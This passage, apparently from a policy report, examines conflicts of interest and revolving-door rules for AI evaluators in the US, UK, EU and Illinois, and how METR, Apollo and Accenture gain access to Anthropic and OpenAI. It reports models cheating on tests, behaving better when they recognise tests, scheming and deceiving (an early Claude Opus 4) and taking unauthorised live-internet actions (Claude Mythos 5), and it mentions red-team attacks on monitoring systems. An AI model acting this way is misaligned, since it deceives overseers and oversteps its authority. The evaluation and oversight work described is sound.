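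A March 2026 legal opinion may lead more people with equity to join the government. Many technology companies pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest over several years. A separate statute, section 209, bars officials from taking outside pay for their government work, and it was unclear whether shares vesting during government service violated it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that the vesting of standardised units earned before government service does not, on its face, violate the statute. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had asked for the opinion because nearly everyone it hoped to recruit from the private sector had substantial deferred pay.

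The opinion leaves section 208 in force. An engineer who joined CAISI from Google with $300,000 of unvested stock might be able to keep it, but would normally be barred from evaluating Gemini. The government could end up with more staff who understand how developers work but are not free to assess the developer they know best.

### Looking for a job while testing models

The rules on job-seeking take effect well before an offer. According to *Seeking Non-Federal Employment* (2026), a guide for staff of the U.S. Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, an official starts seeking employment when she sends a company her CV, or when a company approaches her and she gives any answer other than an outright rejection. Asking for an application form doesn't count. Once she has started seeking employment, she must stop work on matters that would affect the company, unless her supervisor,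 after consulting an ethics official, allows her to continue.

When Mara told Northlake's recruiter that she would be interested after the summer, she would have been seeking employment under this definition. She should have stepped aside that day instead of deciding how to count the model's cheating attempts.

Stricter rules apply once Mara and Northlake are discussing a job with a view to reaching agreement. Section 208 then applies, and her supervisor's earlier permission no longer protects her. If she is senior enough to file public financial disclosures, she must also notify the ethics office within three business days. Northlake may pay her travel costs for an interview if it does so for all candidates, but she must already have stepped aside from any work that could affect Northlake.

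Her disqualification ends if either side turns the other down, or if the company shows no interest within two months after she sends a CV. She could then go back to testing Northlake's models, though she may resent being ignored. The rules also don't cover someone who wants a job at Northlake but hasn't contacted anyone there, because an ethics official would have nothing to check.

The rule for former employers is looser. One example in the regulation on section 208 is an Environmental Protection Agency engineer who used to work for a waste company and will receive a pension of $500 a month from it. He has no disqualifying financial interest in checking whether the company obeys the rules, because his work is unlikely to affect its ability to pay the pension. But he must consider whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality.

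That test comes from another regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, which applies to anyone an official has worked for in the past year. A researcher who moved from Google DeepMind to CAISI would normally stay off Google matters for that year, though the agency can let her take part if it needs her enough. The period is two years if her former employer gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 when she left. METR's outsider test is similar but has no fixed period.

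### After leaving the American institute

Officials who leave CAISI can generally start work at a developer the next day. Section 207 of the criminal code limits what they may say to the government on the developer's behalf, and violations are punishable by up to five years in prison.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026), a former official may never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence a specific matter she worked on. For two years after she leaves, the ban also covers matters under her authority in her last year, even those she had recused herself from. But she can help her new employer behind the scenes. A former CAISI tester could write OpenAI's reply to an evaluation she had run, as long as a colleague sent it and spoke for the company.

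The permanent ban lasts as long as the matter does, but it's not obvious when an evaluation ends. It might end with the report or continue for as long as the same agreement covers the company's later models. Former officials can sometimes pass on scientific or technical information if the Secretary of Commerce has published a certification allowing it. This exception could matter in AI evaluation, where most of the conversation is technical.

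Senior staff face stricter rules, including a one-year ban on lobbying their old department about any matter. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) covers civilian staff with base pay of at least $197,220. Neither this ban nor the others would have stopped Kelly from joining Anthropic.

The rule closest to a cooling-off period applies to purchasing. An official involved in a contract worth more than $10 million may have to wait a year before accepting any pay from the contractor. An evaluation agreement isn't normally a purchase, so an official who assessed the safety of a company's model could face a shorter wait than one who bought computers from it.

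Former officials also may not use nonpublic information, including companies' proprietary information, to benefit a new employer. A former CAISI tester would therefore have to be careful about reusing a technique that had got past another developer's safeguards, though it would be hard to prove that she hadn't come up with it again independently. METR's public rules don't include a ban on using nonpublic information this way.

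### British officials and permission to leave

UK AISI's staff are civil servants, and many need permission before they join a developer. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* are meant to prevent reasonable concern that the hope of a job influenced someone's official work, and to stop new employers from gaining an improper advantage from what a recruit knows.

A civil servant below the most senior grades has to apply for permission to take an outside job only if she meets at least one of seven conditions. These include having had any official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years, and having seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. A tester who had worked on an unreleased Anthropic model would almost certainly have to apply before joining Anthropic, and probably before joining OpenAI too. American law has no equivalent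 check on the commercially sensitive information she might take to a competitor.

| Grade | Period covered | Who decides | What the government usually publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Two years, for every new job | The Prime Minister, advised by the Civil Service Commission | The advice |
| Directors and deputy directors | Two years, if a trigger applies | The department | A summary of the advice and any restrictions |
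| Everyone below | Usually one year, if a trigger applies | The department | Nothing |

The department can approve the move, delay it, or bar the person from certain work at the new employer for up to two years after they leave. If it makes someone wait, it should try to find them other work, and it may pay them if it can't. It must tell the new employer about any conditions. Permanent secretaries normally wait at least three months, but there is no standard wait for testers.

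Under the guidance that accompanies the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, people should not work in a sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility, unless they can show there is no reasonable cause for concern. UK AISI is not a regulator, so this may not apply to its testers. The guidance is also more lenient towards people returning to a former profession, because they already had experience of the sector. That makes sense if the worry is that companies are hiring people for their government contacts, but less so for evaluators, since someone who came from a developer and plans to go back may have stronger ties to the industry than a colleague who has never worked in it.

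The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior moves until it closed in October 2025. *ACOBA's closure* (2025) directs civil servants' applications to the Civil Service Commission. Stuart (2025), the Commission's head, wrote in *Advising on exits* that departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves. So for most testers at UK AISI, the department that runs the institute decides. The Commission is also designing regular audits of how departments handle applications, according to Civil Service World's *Politicians won't be part of new civil service revolving-doors regulation system*.

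The government doesn't normally publish decisions about junior staff, so outsiders can infer very little from the lack of any public statement about Korbak's and Matthews's moves to OpenAI. Their department may or may not have imposed conditions.

These rules cover leaving a post. While in post, British civil servants come under a separate management code, which requires them to declare shares whose value they could affect through their work and to follow instructions about keeping or selling them.

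### EU officials

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models and can evaluate the models itself. Article 11a of the EU Staff Regulations bars its officials from handling a matter in which they have a personal interest, including a family or financial interest, that could impair their independence.

Under Article 16, former officials must tell the Commission about any new job they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. It has 30 working days to decide, and if it doesn't reply by then, the former official can go ahead. Former senior officials also face, in principle, a one-year ban on lobbying their old colleagues on matters they had been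 responsible for.

Of the three systems, only this one and the British one could temporarily stop a tester from joining a developer. Both leave that decision to the employer the tester is leaving, which may be reluctant to use the power if it makes recruiting harder.

### Auditors under the Illinois law

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit its compliance with the law. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor reviews matters such as whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and how good its internal controls are, but doesn't have to test any models.

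The law bans certain ties between the developer and the auditor as organisations. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. If Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire, it couldn't hire Goodfire for this audit, but OpenAI could, because the law has no rule about stakes held by a developer's competitors.

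For individuals, the law relies on disclosure. The audit report must name everyone involved, describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and list any conflicts its staff have. The lead auditor must sign it. Developers have to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, but it would be hard to argue that an auditor's shareholding was a trade secret. The requirement to list any staff conflicts goes further than METR's disclosure commitment, which covers only unmitigated ones.

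The law doesn't define "financial interest" or "conflict of interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that sells the developer other services has a financial interest in it, or whether shares owned by an auditor's employee count as the auditor's. The law also has no rule about staff moving between a developer and its auditor. Suppose Mara leaves Northlake, a developer, on a Friday and joins its auditor on the Monday. She could work on the Northlake audit straight away, and the report would mention her old job only if the auditor considered it a conflict of interest. She could also sign the report as lead auditor and return to Northlake the following week.

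The requirement that the audit follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" may fill this gap. Financial auditors have long had independence rules that cover jobs with clients, and an auditor could reasonably read the phrase as including those rules. Another could reply that AI audits have no generally accepted standards yet, and that the legislature would have written a cooling-off period if it had wanted one, since American law already has one for company accountants.

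The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to have an independent audit and $3 million for later ones. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see unredacted reports, so the state may have difficulty checking what a developer has removed.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of suitable auditors, because accountants may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. Audit firms could respond by hiring from developers, which would make the lack of a rule on staff moves more important. Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits so far, but DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill also includes them.

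### The EU code and advice on writing reports

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, except in some cases, such as when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. To qualify, evaluators need expertise, information security and a willingness to protect confidential information. The code sets no waiting period for staff who move between an evaluator and a developer.

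The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies that includes Britain, the United States and the EU, has also published advice for third-party evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* explains how to run tests that a computer can grade, from choosing a test to fixing errors in its code. It does not cover how to interpret the results, and its table of contents has no heading for conflicts of interest.

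Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* is more helpful. It says an evaluation report should at least disclose potential conflicts of interest, the method, the model's settings and the limits of the results. It asks evaluators to describe their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge whether they need further independent testing. But it does not mention staff members' shares, past jobs or job applications. An evaluator could write that it had received no money from Northlake and believe it had followed the guidance, even if its lead tester had an interview there the next day.

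## What independence do developers ask of the evaluators they admit?

Anthropic asks that its evaluators own no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions don't cover past or future jobs at Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to have accepted any limit on hiring the evaluators it admits.

Evaluators' independence has mattered more since September 2026, when developers began to promise places to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company they assess. No law requires developers to offer these places, and each developer agrees the terms by contract with each evaluator.

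### The promises of September

Until then, evaluators mostly worked from outside the company, on terms the developer set. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR (2026) wrote that both sides informally understood the review to be about confidentiality, and that it had not changed any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

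Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the commitment and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to fill the evaluator's role.

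According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same.

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the relevant commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is much weaker than Amodei's promise, because a company could fulfil it by sending documents to an auditor who never visits its offices.

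### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms in detail. Six METR employees received company hardware, a workspace, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

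Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from evaluators, including customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture. It explains that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and might leak something by accident, and that architecture is rarely very relevant to risk. When it is, staff can share it if they get explicit approval.

The rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, is walled off from the team's work, so only the team's six members can properly check one another's judgement.

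Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR's embedded team is the only one in the top tier so far.

| Tier | Information the evaluator gets | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what a narrow study needs, as chosen by Anthropic | With Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Without approval; Anthropic may redact set categories, and the evaluator may comment on whether the redactions were justified |
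| 3 | Close to an employee's access | Much the same as tier 2 |

Even in the top tier, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR may tell readers what access and information it received.

In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, even though it had announced the narrower categories three weeks earlier. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence.

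Redactions like these make staff ties more important, because readers can't check the redacted evidence and have to trust the few people who saw it. When a test is run on a public model, anyone who distrusts the tester can rerun it.

METR had close access to Anthropic but didn't accept everything the company said. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

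### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what its assessment needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

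Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

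Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This should stop an evaluator from reporting a friend's unsupported assurance. But OpenAI has more reason to confirm a reassuring remark than a damaging one. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a remark, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

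METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

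He also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Such a purchase would move an evaluator's whole staff to the developer at once, and a rule about individual job offers might not cover it.

### What developers mean by independence

Anthropic lists four things an evaluator needs: expertise, independence, enough access to assess the risk, and freedom to publish. It defines independence in terms of equity and dependence. The wording doesn't specify whether the evaluating organisation must own no equity or each of its employees must own none. If the rule applies to each employee, a former Anthropic employee who couldn't sell her shares would have to stay off the team. If she had sold them, she could apparently evaluate Anthropic a week after resigning. Someone whose husband worked there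 could apparently evaluate it too, provided the couple owned no shares.

Anthropic's condition on operational dependence is harder to apply to people who work in its offices on its computers. The company presumably means that an evaluator should be able to survive without it. METR probably could, because developers don't fund it, though losing access and free tokens would hurt its research.

Whether an evaluator passes an independence test can depend on whose money the test counts. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. In 2025, donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue, and donations from Anthropic employees made up 32%. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. A test that counted only money from the company under evaluation would miss the Anthropic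 employees' donations, as would a test that counted only money from companies.

Other developers' public criteria are vaguer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lists "independence of judgment" first among the traits of an effective outside assessment. In its report on such assessments, the Forum also says that people who repeat a developer's tests should be independent of the development process, and that reviewers of the developer's safety arguments need enough independence to challenge built-in assumptions. These are sensible demands, but they would be hard to check in advance, since a company can verify an assessor's shareholdings more easily than their willingness to disagree.

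OpenAI also describes independent testing in terms of method: outside teams use their own techniques to reach a conclusion about a model. The parts of its November agreements that Mowshowitz quotes set no conditions on evaluators' shares or past jobs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) links to separate OpenAI principles for third-party assessments, which may go further. For Google DeepMind, the closest equivalent here is the Frontier Model Forum's report, which describes member companies' practices but doesn't bind them.

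### The open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, published its letter on embedded evaluation on 18 September, within days of the promises by Amodei and Altman. The letter's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan.

The first of the letter's five conditions is that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". This condition bans developer ownership, other significant business with the developer, and rewards for particular findings. It also requires that evaluators have full editorial control and that conflicts be mitigated. The letter also calls for several evaluators at each company, with as much access as highly privileged employees. On transparency, the AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board, and wants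 a time limit on the redaction process.

Transluce founded and chairs the group, according to its *Governance*. Two months after the letter, it became one of OpenAI's assessors. Several other signatories run organisations that might also want such work. They had an interest in embedding going ahead, but that interest can't easily explain a condition that stops evaluators from selling developers other services.

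The letter treats independence mostly as a matter between organisations, which is a weakness. It sets no condition on developers recruiting embedded staff, though a broad duty to mitigate conflicts could cover a job offer. Apollo could meet every specific demand on ownership and payment while OpenAI interviewed all six members of Apollo's team for jobs.

### Accenture as a commercial partner

Anthropic announced another evaluator, the very large consulting firm Accenture, on the day the letter came out. Accenture and its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models, test safeguards and try to break through them. Each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

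Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. An unfavourable evaluation could make Claude harder to sell, so Accenture might lose money even if Anthropic paid the evaluation fee in full.

This tie exists even if nobody changes jobs. An Accenture evaluator could own no Anthropic shares, know nobody there and have no wish to join, yet hope for promotion at a firm with a large Claude business. Recusing her would achieve little, because her replacement would have the same employer. Accenture could separate its evaluators from the Claude business and keep that business from affecting their pay and promotion, but both groups would still answer to the same shareholders.

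However, Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. A firm that sells both companies' models has less reason to favour one of them, though it may want customers to think well of both. Faculty also has relevant experience. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) describes it as a company of more than 400 AI specialists that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety.

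Accenture may meet Anthropic's own test, since a firm of its size probably doesn't depend on one partner, but it would almost certainly violate the letter's ban on other significant commercial business.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), but neither is available yet. The company aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering funding, access and independence.

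### Why working inside could lead to a job

An embedded evaluator can learn things that no test of a finished model would reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model couldn't have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses internally, or from gaps in its monitoring. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

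Evaluators can learn a good deal without working in the developer's office. For a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. But someone in the office may hear about problems in casual conversation that an outside reviewer might not think to ask about.

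An evaluator's months inside a developer can work as a long job interview. The developer sees how she handles its code, data and staff, and she finds out whether she likes the work. By the end she knows the internal tools and has probably met the person who would manage her. Hiring her is less risky for both sides than hiring a stranger.

Embedding also makes it easier for a developer to tell which evaluator is behind a harsh finding. Suppose Northlake admits Mara, the hypothetical evaluator, as one of a team of six. If the team had worked from outside, Northlake might not have known who pressed for a critical paragraph, but now its staff have argued with her about it in person. In the earlier example, a harsh report cost her $90,000 in expected pay. If embedding doubled the damage to her chances of being hired, she would lose $180,000. Embedding could also increase the benefit of showing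 Northlake how good her work is.

Embedding arrangements are only weeks old, so we don't yet know whether they lead to more job offers. In the one relevant public case, Bak-Coleman reported that a METR evaluator had job talks with Anthropic. It isn't clear when the talks started, so they may have had nothing to do with the access.

Embedding might even keep some people at evaluators who would otherwise leave for better data, which was part of Kwa's reason for leaving. A developer that wants the public to trust its evaluators also has a reason not to poach them, at least until their report is published.

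That restraint seems to be voluntary. Anthropic's published terms deal at length with what evaluators might carry to other companies, which is a risk to Anthropic, but they don't cover evaluators joining Anthropic, which is mostly a risk to the public. The contracts aren't public and may contain a hiring clause. OpenAI, for example, included a non-solicitation clause in Barnes's exit agreement.

### How resident nuclear inspectors compare

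Bak-Coleman writes that embedded evaluation borrows from the American practice of stationing government inspectors at nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which employs them, has long worried that inspectors who spend every day at a plant will come to see it as its managers do. It has traditionally limited postings at one site to about seven years, and in its guidance it warns inspectors about social ties with plant staff that could cast doubt on their objectivity. It also bars many of its employees, along with their spouses and minor children, from owning shares in companies on a list of nuclear businesses.

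The share ban is broader than Anthropic's condition because it covers a list of companies, including ones the inspector has never visited. A similar ban for AI evaluators would bar someone evaluating Anthropic from owning shares in OpenAI or Google.

A limit on the length of postings would help less with AI evaluators at present. Apollo's team is staying at OpenAI for only four months, and a limit wouldn't end the friendships, many of which are older than the posting. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

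Rotation is also harder in AI. An inspector can move from one plant to another without carrying much information that the new plant's owner would pay for. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator who leaves one may go straight to its closest rival, knowing the first developer's plans.

The biggest difference between a nuclear inspector and an embedded evaluator is who controls the posting. The inspector is a federal employee, so the same law on job-seeking covers her as covers CAISI's staff, and the plant's owner can't send her away for writing a harsh report. An embedded evaluator from METR or Apollo is inside because the developer agreed to let her in, and that same developer decides whether to invite her back or offer her a job after she has assessed it.

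## Do published evaluations disclose staff conflicts, and do their findings look biased?

METR has disclosed little about ties between its reviewers and the developers they review, and what it does disclose is easy to miss. Its findings don't look biased in favour of a future employer, though. In four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it also criticised the company's evidence at length and once called it inadequate. This is only mildly reassuring, because the published reviews would look much the same if a reviewer had held back a criticism.

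### What evaluators disclose about their staff

METR did not disclose in its October 2025 review or its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* whether any reviewer had worked for Anthropic, owned its shares or hoped for a job there. It doesn't appear to have done so in its May 2026 review either. In all three, METR described the reviewers only as a small team. It disclosed far more about the two organisations, including what Anthropic showed METR, what Anthropic could redact or veto, and how METR's criticisms changed between drafts.

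A footnote to the October 2025 review discloses that, before the review began, a few METR staff had commented informally, as individuals, on earlier drafts of the report under review. Someone who has advised on a document may be slow to find fault with it, and financial auditors treat checking their own work as a threat to independence. METR didn't say whether any of those staff joined the review team.

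The review doesn't mention another possible tie. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the document under review, lists Holden Karnofsky as one of the main report's four authors. According to Gyges, Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had funded the organisation METR grew out of. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees once held prominent jobs at Coefficient Giving. If any of them worked on the review, they may have been judging the work of a former boss. METR didn't name the review team, so outsiders can't check whether any of them did.

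METR named the contributors to its October 2026 review. A reader who looks up Jurkovic and colleagues can learn that Barnes once worked at OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Names alone don't reveal shareholdings, partners' employers or job applications, but they give readers a place to start looking.

Disclosures about independence often concern organisations rather than individual staff. METR (2026) opened its September summary of an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 with a "note on independence", disclosing that it had worked unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The text came from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests itself. Readers need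 to know all this to decide how far to trust the summary, whether or not METR's staff have personal ties to Anthropic.

The clearest disclosure about an individual is the one in METR's November 2026 assessment about job talks with Anthropic. The broadest is METR's admission, which Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. The admission is candid, but readers can't connect it with any finding because they don't know, for example, whether the person who graded Anthropic's answers is friends with the person who wrote them.

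Bak-Coleman gives an example from another evaluator, Transluce. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. The AEF-1 checklist covers only current jobs, so evaluators could complete it without mentioning the consulting. Hewitt's past work for OpenAI doesn't mean that he judged the model leniently, and he may have known better than most people where to look for faults.

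Neither Apollo nor UK AISI is known to list its testers' former employers or shareholdings alongside its results. UK AISI's staff have to declare some of these interests to their department, so officials may know about interests that readers don't.

### How far METR disagreed with Anthropic

In three of its reviews, METR rated Anthropic's main claims one by one and graded its own criticisms, so it's possible to count them.

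| Review | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Significant issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage risk | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| March 2026, sabotage risk | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| May 2026, automated research | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The last row uses METR's updated review. The original had one more significant issue and one more minor one.

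METR rated 36 claims and disagreed with none of them. This could reflect bias toward Anthropic, but it could also have happened without any. Many of the claims overlap. Anthropic argued separately that each of eight or nine routes to a catastrophe added little risk, and a reviewer who accepts one of these arguments will probably accept most of the others. METR would also have been right to agree if the risk was low.

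METR's written criticisms are tougher than the ratings. In March 2026 it had two major disagreements with Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It thought Anthropic's tests for harmful goals might be unreliable, because the model could probably recognise artificial scenarios and behave better in them. It also thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests.

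METR also published several details unfavorable to Anthropic. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though the two sets of tests weren't identical. Anthropic had also told METR privately that one of Anthropic's sabotage experiments had methodological problems. METR wrote that this made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A reviewer trying to please Anthropic could have left that sentence out without outsiders noticing.

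The best example of METR becoming harder to satisfy is its response to Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the employees thought it could. In March, METR pointed out that three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, and that they changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but it rated the problem with Anthropic's reporting of the survey as minor.

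By May Anthropic had told METR that one of those five people never directly answered the question. METR now counted the misreported answer as a significant issue. It wrote that an accurate summary would have said fifteen people thought the chance was below 50% and one had not answered. METR also criticised the survey's design. Employees read in the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to rule a danger level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR asked for neutral wording and an answer such as "less than 1%".

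Both reviews of Opus 4.6 relied on evidence that Anthropic could not have had when it released the model. In March METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May it said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. So METR's agreement shouldn't be read as approval of the case Anthropic made at release.

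METR decided not to test Anthropic's monitors for its October 2025 review. Five months later, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that outside testing of the monitors was worth doing, although the test METR dropped was of a different kind and might not have found any of these vulnerabilities.

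METR's October 2026 review was lighter than the others. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions before publication. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section on METR questioning the risk report's methodology.

By then Anthropic had raised its own estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company kept its risk estimate for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. The new report covered later models, so these changes don't show that METR was wrong to accept "very low" for Opus 4.6.

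Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its safety classifiers, in the chemical and biological category, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. METR hadn't reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the previous risk report, so its team could have missed such a gap regardless of who was on it. An evaluator's choice of what to cover can matter more than any bias in its judgments.

In November, METR found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, which was unwelcome to the company. One evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic during that assessment. Even if the talks made that person more lenient, METR still published the finding. But colleagues may have insisted on it, and readers can't tell whether the talks had any effect without knowing what the evaluator worked on.

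### OpenAI, Apollo and the British institute

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol follows a similar pattern. METR publicised the model's cheating but concluded that the model fell short of "Critical" for self-improvement. Kwa's opinion that Sol should have counted as "High", the level below, is compatible with that conclusion, but it shows how an evaluator could be lenient without writing anything false, by focusing on the question with the more favourable answer. There is no sign that METR chose its question for that reason.

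In October 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They too found several new vulnerabilities. Findings like these are fairly good evidence of effort, because the developer can check that each vulnerability is real. They don't show how many others the testers missed or left out.

Apollo's best-known adverse finding concerned an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In 2025 Apollo advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived people so often. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. Apollo generally charges its clients, so this is an example of a commercial evaluator being blunt. But Anthropic never released that version, and publishing criticism of a draft does a company less harm than publishing criticism of a product it is selling.

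UK AISI has published unfavourable findings about a finished model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The report could have embarrassed both organisations, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic accepted that the model had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

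These cases are evidence against the idea that evaluators with friends at a developer simply suppress whatever might hurt it. The institute has hired former developer employees, including Irving and Korbak, but there is no evidence that either worked on the Mythos test, so the test can't show how a former employee behaves when judging his old company.

### The critics' case about staff

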